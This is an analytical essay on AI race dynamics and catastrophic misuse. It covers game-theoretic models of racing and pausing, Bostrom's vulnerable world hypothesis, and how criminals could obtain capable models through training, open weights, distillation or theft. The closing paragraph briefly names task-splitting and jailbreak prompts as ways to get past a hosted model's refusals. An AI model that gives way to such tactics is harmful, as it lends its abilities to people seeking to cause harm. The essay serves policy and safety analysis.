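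A reckless rival with a safety level of 0 has a score equal to its skill. To stay ahead of it, the leader can't choose a safety level above 0.3, because its skill is only 0.3 higher than the rival's. The chance of disaster is then 70%, compared with 40% against the careful rival. If the leader chose 0.6, it would lose the race, and disaster would be certain because the winner would have taken no precautions.

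So the leader's extra safety in the first case came from its rival's fear of disaster. In this example, a lead of 0.5 is enough for complete safety against a careful rival, but the leader needs a lead of 1 against a reckless one. If the reckless team is in front, nobody can beat it at any level of safety, and the race ends in disaster every time in the model. But a careful rival with an enmity of 1, meaning it minds losing as much as it minds a disaster, is exactly as dangerous to the leader as a reckless one.

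Bova and colleagues use the model to test the windfall clause, a proposal that AI companies promise to give away much of any enormous profit they make. The promise makes losing less painful, which lowers the enmity. If companies with an enmity of 0.5 pledge half of the prize, and consider the donations 20% as bad as a disaster, their effective enmity falls to about 0.28. A leader with a lead of 0.3 then chooses complete safety. Against the reckless rival, the clause has no effect, because the leader's limit is still 0.3 whatever either side's enmity. The rival might also refuse to sign, and in the version that Bova and colleagues propose, the pledge takes effect only if every competitor has signed.

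In the pacing model of Fudenberg and Koh, a leader can also slow down for a while. As in the earlier example, the leader is at the safety threshold and its rival is slightly behind, but the rival now races forever. The effective hazard is 0.9, or a 59% chance of disaster in each unit of time. If the leader slows down until its rival catches up and then races, its future is worth 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit. If it races from the start, its future is worth 0.3448. The leader therefore races, although racing from the start is worth only about 1.5% more.

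The slowdown helps so little because it works only while the leader is ahead. Until the rival catches up, the leader's speed determines whether the frontier stays within the safety threshold. After that, the rival can push the frontier forward whether or not the leader slows down, so the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety.

Above the upper cutoff, a hazard of 1.0 in this example, that short period is worth the sacrifice. The rival's recklessness does not affect this decision, because the leader expects nothing in return. A very dangerous technology can lead a selfish developer to show some restraint next to a reckless one, but this only delays the danger. The delay would be worth more if safety research could catch up in that time, but in the model safety advances at a fixed speed whatever the firms do.

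### How much doubt can an agreement survive?

In all these cases the careful developer knows what its rival is like, but in practice it has to guess. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who indicated at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that he would probably call for a pause if he could be sure all his rivals would join. He can't be sure, so whether he would call for one depends on how much doubt he could accept.

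In the stag hunt table used earlier, A does better to pause only if the chance that B pauses is above two thirds. If A expects B to pause unless B is reckless, A should pause only if the chance that B is reckless is below one third.

With more rivals, much less doubt about each one is enough to prevent a pause. Suppose A has five rivals, and a single one racing would spoil the pause as thoroughly as B would. A now needs the chance that all five are careful to be above two thirds. If each is reckless independently with probability p, then (1 − p)⁵ must be above two thirds, so p must be below about 8%. If A thinks each rival is 90% likely to be careful, it still faces a 41% chance that at least one is reckless, so it races. With ten rivals, the limit on p is about 4%.

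The limit depends on the assumption that rivals are reckless independently of one another. Developers may instead be reckless for a common reason, such as having all accepted the same argument that the danger is exaggerated. In the extreme case where either all five rivals are reckless or none is, the limit rises back to one third. A can also be more relaxed if it is sure that a particular rival is too weak to matter.

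Doubt can also prevent a pause when nobody is reckless. Suppose A thinks there is a 20% chance that B is reckless, which is well within the limit. But A also thinks there is a 25% chance that B, if careful, would be too worried about A to pause. A's estimate of the total chance that B races is then 20% plus 25% of 80%, or 40%. This is above the limit, so A races, as a careful B might have feared.

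The one third comes from illustrative payoffs, and other payoffs give very different limits. In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm is either rational or a "crazy" type that never stops. A firm that stops cannot start again, and the danger lasts until both firms have stopped. In the main example, two firms that stop at once get a payoff of 10, in units of their current profit. Racing forever is worth 1.18, because it is certain to end in disaster. If one firm stops and the other never does, the firm that stops gets 0.74, because the disaster still happens and the firm earns less until then.

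A firm that stops can therefore gain almost 9 units and lose less than half a unit. If each firm could see immediately that the other had stopped, a rational firm would be willing to stop first if it thought there was at least a 5% chance that its rival was rational. So a developer that sees the race as nearly certain death should stop even if it thinks its rival is unlikely to be rational, while one that expects to do fairly well out of racing, as in the stag hunt table, needs to be much more confident in its rival before stopping.

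News of a stop may take time to arrive. If it takes two units of time on average, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give three ranges:

| Chance that the rival is rational | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Both firms race to disaster in every equilibrium |
| About 9% to 17% | Rational firms may stop together at once, or never stop |
| Above about 17% | A rational firm gains by stopping first if its rival would otherwise race until it heard the news |

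In the top range, two rational firms can still race forever, but not often. If each thinks the other is equally likely to be rational or crazy, the chance of this is at most about 4%.

Faster news about whether a rival has stopped does not always help. It makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival responds sooner. But it also makes breaking an agreement to stop together more attractive, because a firm can keep racing until it confirms that the other has stopped. In the example, if there is an 8% chance that the rival is rational, the firms can agree to stop together when news takes more than about 2.3 units of time. When news takes between 0.6 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. When it takes less than 0.6 units, stopping first becomes worthwhile. This complicates the case for putting outside evaluators inside AI companies. If developers seriously suspect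 each other of being reckless, a modest improvement in monitoring could make each wait for the others, and only a large improvement would get them to stop.

These limits concern whether careful firms stop, but a crazy firm carries on regardless. If each of two firms has a 10% chance of being crazy, there is a 19% chance that at least one is. If either firm is crazy, disaster is certain in this model, however well the agreement works between rational firms.

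### Does recklessness spread?

In the models so far, careful developers calculate their best response to a reckless one, but real developers may simply imitate whoever seems to be doing well. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, simulated this with the race model of Han, Pereira and colleagues, in which players tend to copy whoever is more successful. They kept only the players who always follow safety procedures and those who never do, and included "zealots", who never change their behaviour whatever it earns them.

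Most of the zealots in the study are safe, and their influence depends on their position in the network. In a network where a few hubs compete with very many others, safe zealots at the hubs make the rest of the population safer. In a long race with a population of 1,000, a single safe zealot at the largest hub usually leads everyone to develop safely.

Cimpeanu and colleagues model unsafe zealots only in their supplement, where they fixed the behaviour of 10% of a population in which everybody competes with everybody and observed the other 90%. The zealots had very little effect, whether they were safe or unsafe. Players copy successful strategies, so few imitate zealots whose strategy does badly, and zealots whose strategy does well only do what the others would have learned to do anyway. The researchers suggest that zealots would matter more if players imitated each other less strictly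 according to success.

That is mildly reassuring about imitation, but not about disaster. When unsafe development goes wrong in this model, the players who took the risk lose their gains and everyone else carries on. An unsafe zealot therefore can't destroy the whole population, which is the main thing people fear from a reckless developer. Cimpeanu and colleagues also placed only safe zealots at the hubs. A leading AI company resembles a hub more than a random member of a crowd, and if a safe hub can make a population safe, an unsafe one might well make it unsafe.

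*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* provides some evidence on how people respond to an unsafe rival. Participants, recruited online, played in pairs. Each played a company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. A Safe choice moved the company forward by 1 step and an Unsafe one by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more immediately, with 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe rival. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and participants did not know when it would end. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied participants split the prize.

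A participant who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half of the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

The researchers analysed data from 338 participants, and neither of their preregistered hypotheses held up. Participants facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, and a separate test of risk appetite did not predict participants' choices. The findings that give the paper its title come from analyses the researchers chose afterwards, so they need confirmation.

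The rival's previous move was the best predictor of an Unsafe choice. For a participant who had just played Safe and was level in the race, the odds of switching to Unsafe were 80% to 90% higher if the rival had just played Unsafe. The evidence that falling behind makes people less safe is weaker. Among participants who had just played Safe against a Safe rival, those further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Among those who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, those further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The researchers caution that these are associations, since each choice depends on everything both players have done before.

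If real developers behave like the participants, one that never plays safe will lead its rivals to make unsafe choices, including some rivals that would otherwise have been careful. The experiment may understate this effect because the risk was private. An Unsafe rival could take the prize but could not cause a disaster for both, and participants who matched that rival raised their own chance of losing everything. In Polborn's model, a careful developer that catches up with a reckless one adds no risk, so it has even less reason to hold back.

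## What changes when many small actors could do great harm with AI?

A reckless developer wants to win the race, so a careful rival can try to beat it, buy it off or persuade it of the danger. None of this works on a criminal or terrorist who uses AI but doesn't develop it. A ransomware gang loses nothing if a careful developer builds the most powerful model first, and it may even gain if it can use that model.

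Nobody can bargain with such actors as a group. An agreement needs parties who can find each other and keep promises, and no one can sign for all extortionists. In the pacing model of Fudenberg and Koh, the threat of an endless race can make each firm keep its promise, but that threat does not deter a gang with no AI profits to lose.

Deterrence works on some small actors, because most criminals want to stay out of prison and spend their money. It works badly on people who expect to die in their attack, or who are sure that nobody will trace it to them. There have always been a few such people, and civilisation has survived them because each could do only limited damage.

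### Easy nukes

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would happen if that limit disappeared. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

His main example changes one fact of physics. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Suppose that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have explained the danger to his colleagues without spreading the secret. A government could close every physics department, but somebody would leak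 the method or rediscover it, and no government could confiscate all the glass, metal and batteries in the world. Extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no authority can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide variety of motives. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or something equally bad.

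Some actors belong to the "apocalyptic residual", people who would act to destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an undeterrable residual of this kind, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

A technology that does more damage per use can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to use. If five semi-skilled people need a year to build one crude nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. The second case is closer to what people fear from AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes how AI could greatly increase the number of potential bad actors by giving more people expert knowledge,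 while gene synthesis gets cheaper. Nielsen's (2023) notes on Bostrom's hypothesis discuss a related idea called "recipes for ruin".

Bostrom distinguishes easy nukes from arms races. In an arms race, a few powerful actors with ordinary motives have incentives to do something terrible, and he gives a race to superintelligence as a possible example. Even a few of them becoming more peaceful would help. With easy nukes, almost everybody already has good reason to refrain, and the danger comes from the very few who don't. One actor becoming more careful does almost nothing to stop them.

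### How much does the number of people matter?

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, turned this worry into a formula while trying to explain why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations. Suppose N people each have the means to end civilisation, and each uses it in a given year with probability p. One person refrains for a year with probability 1 − p, so all of them refrain with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. For small p, this is very close to exp(−Np), which gives

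yearly risk = 1 − exp(−Np)

The median time until somebody acts is about 0.7 / (Np) years. If p is one in ten million, the results are:

| People with the means | Risk in one year | Risk in ten years | Median survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 7,000 years |
| 1,000,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 7 years |

The people in the second row are no more violent than those in the first. There are just more of them.

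To get a rough idea of N for biotechnology, Sotos searched a database of medical research for papers on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found over 1.5 million different author names, about 180,000 of them on five or more papers. Far fewer people actually engineer organisms, and none of them is known to be able to end civilisation, so these figures show only how many people have relevant training. He suggests that a few innovations could raise N to 10,000. At the same p, civilisation would have a 1% chance of ending within ten years. If median survival is 600 years with a constant N, it falls to about 190 years when N grows by 1% a year.

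### Intent, failure and defence

The formula treats ability and intent as unrelated. The risk depends on the sum of everyone's probabilities of acting, and a few determined people can make up most of that sum. Ten people who each have a one in ten chance of acting in a given year are about as dangerous as ten million people at one in ten million. A tool that gives a million pharmacists a new ability may therefore add almost no risk, even though it could be disastrous in the hands of ten committed attackers.

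Today, the people most able to do great harm may well be less likely to want to. Virologists train for years, and they usually have careers to protect and colleagues who might notice something odd. If AI gives similar skills to outsiders, it could raise the average chance that a capable person acts (p) as well as the number of capable people (N). But some people may also acquire a skill because they want to destroy. In Sotos's model, a single capable person who is certain to act reduces the survival time to zero.

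The model also ignores failed attempts. N includes only people who can both make and deliver a weapon, but the model assumes that the weapon always works once someone triggers it. If one attempt in twenty succeeds, the yearly risk with a million people falls from 9.5% to 0.5%. AI could raise both N and the success rate. If it multiplied N by ten and doubled the success rate, a small risk would become about twenty times larger.

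Better defences can lower the risk. If the risk of disaster starts at about 10% a year and defences halve it every year, the risk over all future time is only 18%, whereas a constant 10% a year makes disaster practically certain in the end. Sotos doubts that defenders would do so well. To stop an engineered pandemic, they may have to detect it, identify the cause, and make and distribute billions of doses before it spreads too far. Each remedy might also work against only one kind of attack. If a million kinds were possible and each took a year to counter, people would be exposed for a million years.

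Finally, people do not act independently. One spectacular attack may inspire others, and ten conspirators may make only one attempt. Not knowing p also creates a less obvious kind of dependence. Suppose p is equally likely to be zero for everyone or two in ten million for everyone. With a million capable people, the risk in the first year is 9.1%, almost the same as before. But the risk over fifty years is 50% instead of 99%, because there is a 50% chance that p is zero and nobody ever acts.

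These corrections can change the answer by a factor of ten or a hundred, so the table isn't a forecast. Even with them, it's unclear how much it would help to have fewer people with murderous intentions. In Sotos's formula, halving p halves the risk when the risk is small. Bostrom thinks that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because he doesn't know whether it would take one attacker, hundreds or many thousands to devastate civilisation. Halving a number changes it by 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which would rarely change the outcome if the uncertainty covers three to six orders of magnitude.

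### Is the world really vulnerable?

The economist Robin Hanson, in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, objects that he has yet to see a data series in which small groups become more destructive over time, whether with guns, bombs, germs or computer hacking. This only slightly weakens the hypothesis itself, because a black ball could arrive without any trend leading up to it. Bostrom also treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Hanson's objection is much stronger against people who say that N is already growing fast, because they should have data for a claim about the present.

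Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that people reason badly about policy when they start from unlikely extremes. Bostrom describes an extreme remedy, a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones while AI watches for suspicious activity. It would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. The system is meant to control the residual of actors who would do great harm, but it might enlarge that group by radicalising people. It could also make tyranny permanent.

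Bostrom admits the danger of tyranny and does not claim that surveillance is desirable overall, only that vulnerability is a reason in its favour. He argues against waiting for a specific threat to appear, because the warning might come only hours or days ahead, while a surveillance system would take years to build. He suggests building it early, keeping it in reserve, and requiring several independent parties to agree before anyone uses it. His point about timing is good, but it supports narrower preparations just as well, such as having a few closely monitored companies make all synthetic DNA. He recommends starting with partial measures of that kind.

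### When the actors mean well

A large number of actors can be dangerous even if none of them wants to do harm. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which each member can take some step alone and wants to take it only if it would benefit everyone. Each member estimates the benefit with some error. If the step is harmful, the member who most overestimates the benefit is likely to go ahead. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin, a landowner who thought a few could do little harm, did so, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

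The arithmetic is almost the same as in Sotos's model, but p is now the probability of an honest mistake. Suppose the true value of the step is −1 and people's errors in estimating it are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16% chance of thinking the step is beneficial. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%. Developers who each decide whether to publish a powerful model could be in this position, since none of them can take the model back once it is published.

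The curse also applies when any one member can spoil a joint effort. A developer could wreck a pause without being reckless or malicious if it sincerely believes the pause would do more harm than good.

Unlike terrorists, well-meaning actors have a reason to accept a remedy for the unilateralist's curse. They can share information, hold a vote, or act only when the benefit looks large enough to allow for their own likely error. In 1974, many American biologists agreed to suspend recombinant DNA research until they had discussed its safety together, and the suspension held until they agreed on guidelines the following year. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse is not a flaw that affects all agents, and Bostrom and colleagues themselves show that sufficiently rational agents can manage it without communicating.

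*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* raises the more basic objection that lone dissenters have often done good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favour their principle of conformity. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. They reply that people may remember successes better than failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that some extra unilateral action did them good. But even if dissent is often beneficial, that isn't a reason to let more people make pathogens.

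### What a frontier-only model misses

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the more capable firm creates danger, so a harmful user behind the frontier adds no risk. The risk is the same whether ten people or ten million can use a slightly weaker model. Polborn's weakest-link model has a similar gap, because only the least strict developer's choice matters.

The safety threshold may not fully cover misuse, even if it represents the preparedness of institutions, as Fudenberg and Koh say it might. Institutions that can cope with a hundred capable criminals may not cope with a million. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, risk also stays the same or falls during a pause as safety catches up, but in reality it may rise if more people get access to AI models that already exist.

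### Four ways to put them in

The simplest addition to the model is a player who always attacks. This works for a reckless developer, because other developers can respond by racing or holding back, but a terrorist may give them nothing to respond to. If an attack lowers every payoff in the stag hunt table by 1, whatever the developers do, they are worse off, but the two-thirds threshold for pausing stays the same.

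A modeller could instead assume that each rival is malicious with some probability, as *Racing to Ruin* does with its "crazy" firms. That makes sense for a company or government whose intentions are unclear, but little sense for terrorists in general, because everyone knows that some exist. If a developer treated them all as possible rivals, it would be sure that at least one would refuse to pause, so it would never pause either. This would be a mistake, because a terrorist cell that uses AI but doesn't develop it can't take the prize while the developers wait.

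Criminals and terrorists are better modeled as an outside risk that grows as AI spreads. Suppose 1,000 people can cause a catastrophe this year, the number grows tenfold every year, and each person's yearly chance of causing one, p, is still one in ten million. The risk of a catastrophe over four years is then 10.5%. If slower progress at the frontier meant that each tenfold increase took two years, the risk would be only 0.5%. A pause would reduce the risk much less if the dangerous models were already public, because people could keep learning to use them.

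This kind of risk can make developers either more or less willing to hold back. Suppose that racing by either or both developers makes misuse worse and lowers both developers' payoffs by 0.5. In the stag hunt, pausing then becomes worthwhile for a developer when its rival is 57% likely to pause, down from 67%. But if a constant outside risk threatens the firms' profits whatever they do, it has the same effect in Fudenberg and Koh's equations as making the firms less patient. It can therefore make them less willing to pace, because they have less reason to protect future profits that somebody else may destroy.

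The remaining option is to put a time limit on any slowdown. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) sets one for two rival countries. As computing power grows during a pause, a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves the other less time to respond. In one example, the countries can sustain cooperation through month 18.9. A similar limit might suit a small group that could eventually train a dangerous model on its own hardware. It is a poor fit for people who only use other developers' models, because they can't overtake a frozen frontier and some may already have all they need to do harm. Their numbers also grow gradually, so there may be no particular month when a pause stops being worthwhile.

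### The case for a separate model

There is a good case for leaving criminals and terrorists out of race models and studying misuse separately. One reason is that studying such people teaches us little about how incentives cause disasters. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* also treats misuse and misaligned AI as distinct routes to catastrophe, with different mechanisms and different assumptions about what AI can do. The remedies differ too. Bostrom argues that dangerous races between states call for global governance, while nuclear weapons that were easy to make would call mainly for policing. The two problems also need different data, since we can't estimate how many people would release a pathogen from a company's profits.

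Separate models can still share results. A race model could predict how fast the frontier advances. A misuse model could then add a delay before others get the same capability, and estimate N, p and the success rate for each year. This works as long as misuse doesn't change what developers do. But a serious attack might lead governments to impose a pause, and fear of terrorists might persuade careful developers to speed up. In either case, the modeller would have to solve the two models together.

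## How do such actors get powerful AI, and how far behind are they?

The harm criminals and terrorists can do with AI depends partly on their lag, the time between when a model first reaches a capability and when they get it. A small group that trained its own model would be years behind the frontier, but one that downloads somebody else's is only a few months behind.

### Training a model

The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At an illustrative rent of $2 per chip per hour, the computing would cost about $8 million and occupy 1,900 chips for three months. At the same rate, the computing for OpenAI's GPT-5 would cost about $90 million, though Epoch AI's estimate of the operations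 it took is speculative. These figures exclude staff, data and failed experiments.

A drug cartel could afford $8 million, but it would have more trouble hiring people who know how to train such a model and renting 1,900 chips without anyone asking why. There is no public evidence that a criminal gang or terrorist group has trained a large model from scratch. But the number of legal developers has grown quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 29 organisations had already trained models with more computing power than GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020.

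Training also keeps getting cheaper. The computing for GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of this. The access effect is that more actors can afford to reach a given capability. The performance effect is that everybody gets a better model for the same money, so the developers with the most computing power still reach new capabilities first. A dangerous capability therefore tends to appear first at a few large companies and then spread to others.

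*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. At that rate, a smaller developer could match today's $100 million training run in two years for about $2.8 million ($100 million / 36), which is the access effect. A leader that still spends $100 million would get the equivalent of 36 times as much computing for it, which is the performance effect. The smaller developer would therefore reach the old frontier but remain as far behind the new one as before.

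More generally, a developer whose budget is 1/r of the leader's is ln(r) / ln(6) years behind. A group with $100,000 would reach the level of a $100 million run after 3.9 years. If the leader also increases its budget tenfold, the group needs another 1.3 years to reach the leader's new level.

The sixfold figure is uncertain, and the result is very sensitive to it. An earlier estimate by Ho and colleagues was threefold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold to 60-fold by tracking the most efficient models of 2023 to 2025 and including improvements made after the initial training.

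| Yearly fall in computing needed | Cost of matching a $100 million run after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | $33 million | $11 million |
| 6-fold | $17 million | $2.8 million |
| 16-fold | $6.3 million | $390,000 |
| 60-fold | $1.7 million | $28,000 |

Some recent models have caught up using far less computing. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, Kimi K2.5 scored 148 and GPT-5 scored 150. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and, if the speculative figure for GPT-5 is right, used about an eleventh of the computing. But a developer that catches up this fast may have had help from the leaders' own models, and one without that help should not expect to do as well.

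The calculation also leaves out falling chip prices, which lower the cost further. But it ignores obstacles too. Companies keep many of their best methods secret, and a newcomer has to find out by trial and error what an experienced team already knows. Some improvements may help large training runs more than small ones. Running the trained model also takes hardware.

### Can volunteers do without a data centre?

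Volunteers can train a fairly large model by connecting their machines over the internet. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect coordinated the training of the 10-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-1 on machines on three continents. In 2026 a network called Templar trained Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The training took 4.8 × 10²³ operations by the usual rule of six per parameter per token, about a twelfth of what Kimi K2.5 needed. In its developers' tests, Covenant-72B did about as well as the largest version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023.

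Slow connections are one obstacle. In ordinary training, the machines exchange updates after every step. For a 10-billion-parameter model, one uncompressed update is about 20 gigabytes, which would take 27 minutes to send over a home connection of 100 megabits per second. Volunteer networks send less data by letting each machine train alone for many steps and then compressing its update.

Memory limits are harder to get round. A top gaming card has 32 gigabytes of memory. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters, so just storing it at one byte per parameter would take about 94 such cards, and training takes several times more memory than storage. Contributors to the large projects have therefore mostly supplied servers with data-centre chips, though the servers weren't all in one big data centre.

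Networks of volunteers who train AI models together could eventually make it hard to control AI by monitoring data centres. They offer little to a terrorist cell now, because the cell would have to recruit strangers, any of whom might expose it, and the model they trained would be worse than those it can already download for free. The networks would matter much more if companies stopped publishing good models.

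### Downloading one

An open-weight model's trained parameters, or weights, are public, so anyone with enough hardware can run and alter it. Downloading one is free, but running a large one takes rented servers and roughly the skill of a competent system administrator. Many hosting companies will run it for customers who lack that skill.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports what it cost to have models attack a simulated company network, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. An attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which customers can use only through services Anthropic controls. It cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Prices also fall quickly. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch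 and colleagues (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark performance at the frontier drops by a factor of five to ten every year.

The developer of an open-weight model can't ban a user or take the model back. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but small teams can undo that training cheaply, as Bernardi and colleagues note. WormGPT, an early chatbot for criminals, was advertised in 2023 and was reportedly based on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021.

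### How far behind are open-weight models?

Nearly everyone who measures this lag takes an open-weight model, finds the first closed model that did equally well, and counts the time between the two releases. Their estimates differ mainly because they test different things.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models from different years on a single index of general ability. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December. These are lags at release, and people who rely on open weights fall further behind until a better open-weight model comes out. On 3 December, the best model they could get only matched one released 93 days earlier.

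Epoch AI's index puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finds longer lags. It uses item response theory, a method from school testing, to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty together from which models solved which tasks. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 performed about as well as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In April, CAISI had estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

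For misuse, measuring hacking directly is more useful. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could attempt to ones that need an expert. It also used "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack. One of these, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from almost seven months earlier on the ranges. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

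Newer results are similar. In October, Barry reported for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matched the level that closed frontier models had reached six to seven months earlier. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the gap has broadly held since July. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November, did about as well as an Anthropic model from June on three new ranges.

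The danger can change even if the lag stays steady, because both sides keep getting better. A steady lag can also hide large differences on the hardest tasks. The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, while the best closed models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. On The Last Ones, it typically reached step 17, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, which may be enough for a criminal who can try again on another poorly defended company.

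Public tests probably make the lag look too short, since developers can tune their models to do well on them. *How far behind are open models?* finds, across 17 benchmarks, a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on those with secret questions. The estimates also measure the lag from a closed model's release, although its developer may have had the capability for months before then. AISI's method makes the lag look too long, because its testers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models. Four to eight months is a fair estimate of the lag for the best open-weight models, and the lag in hacking is nearer the middle of that range than the bottom.

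Few people can run a 3-trillion-parameter model at home, but smaller models can run on a single gaming card that costs under $2,500. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models of this size matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It compared scores on four tests, including graduate-level science questions and people's votes on which chatbot gave the better answer. Epoch AI warned that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models than large ones for particular tests.

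The lag may have grown since then. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a model as good as GLM-5.2 would fit on one such card by late 2027. GLM-5.2 is about level with a closed model from December 2025, so a single card would then be about two years behind. Osman called his forecast conservative, but it is only one practitioner's guess. Still, for attackers who can't rent servers, perhaps because they fear leaving a trail, one or two years is a better estimate of the lag than a few months.

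### Copying a model or stealing it

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which copies much of its ability at lower cost. A graduate student can do this on a small scale. For *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues collected 1,000 worked answers from a Google model and trained an open-weight model on them for 26 minutes, using 16 chips. The resulting model beat an early OpenAI reasoning model on competition mathematics. But the open-weight model was already good, and the training improved it in only a few areas.

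AI companies have done this on a much larger scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract more than 16 million exchanges from its models. According to The Decoder, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios later also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that Chinese laboratories stay close to the frontier partly through such campaigns.

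Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses of distillation and wants the US government to act against them, so it has a motive to make distillation sound important. Nobody outside those companies knows how much they gained from it, and they also have excellent researchers, as Anthropic acknowledges. But a developer can't distil a capability until somebody else has built it and lets customers use it.

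A thief who copies a company's weights could get the best model available, including one the company has not released. The thief would need an insider or very good hackers, and enough servers to run the model. The known cases are leaks rather than break-ins. Llama, Meta's first large open model, appeared online a week after Meta offered it to selected researchers in 2023. In 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a model from the French company. A state-backed group seems more likely than a terrorist cell to steal a frontier model, but if the group posted the model online, the cell would have it too.

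### Using someone else's service or computers

The quickest way to use a frontier model is to open an account, which costs a few dollars and involves no lag behind the public frontier. It is harder to get the model to help with something harmful and to keep the company from noticing. A user can split a harmful task into parts that look innocent, or use a "jailbreak", a prompt worded to get around the model's refusals. The company can watch for both and close the account, so open weights appeal to people who want to keep working undisturbed.

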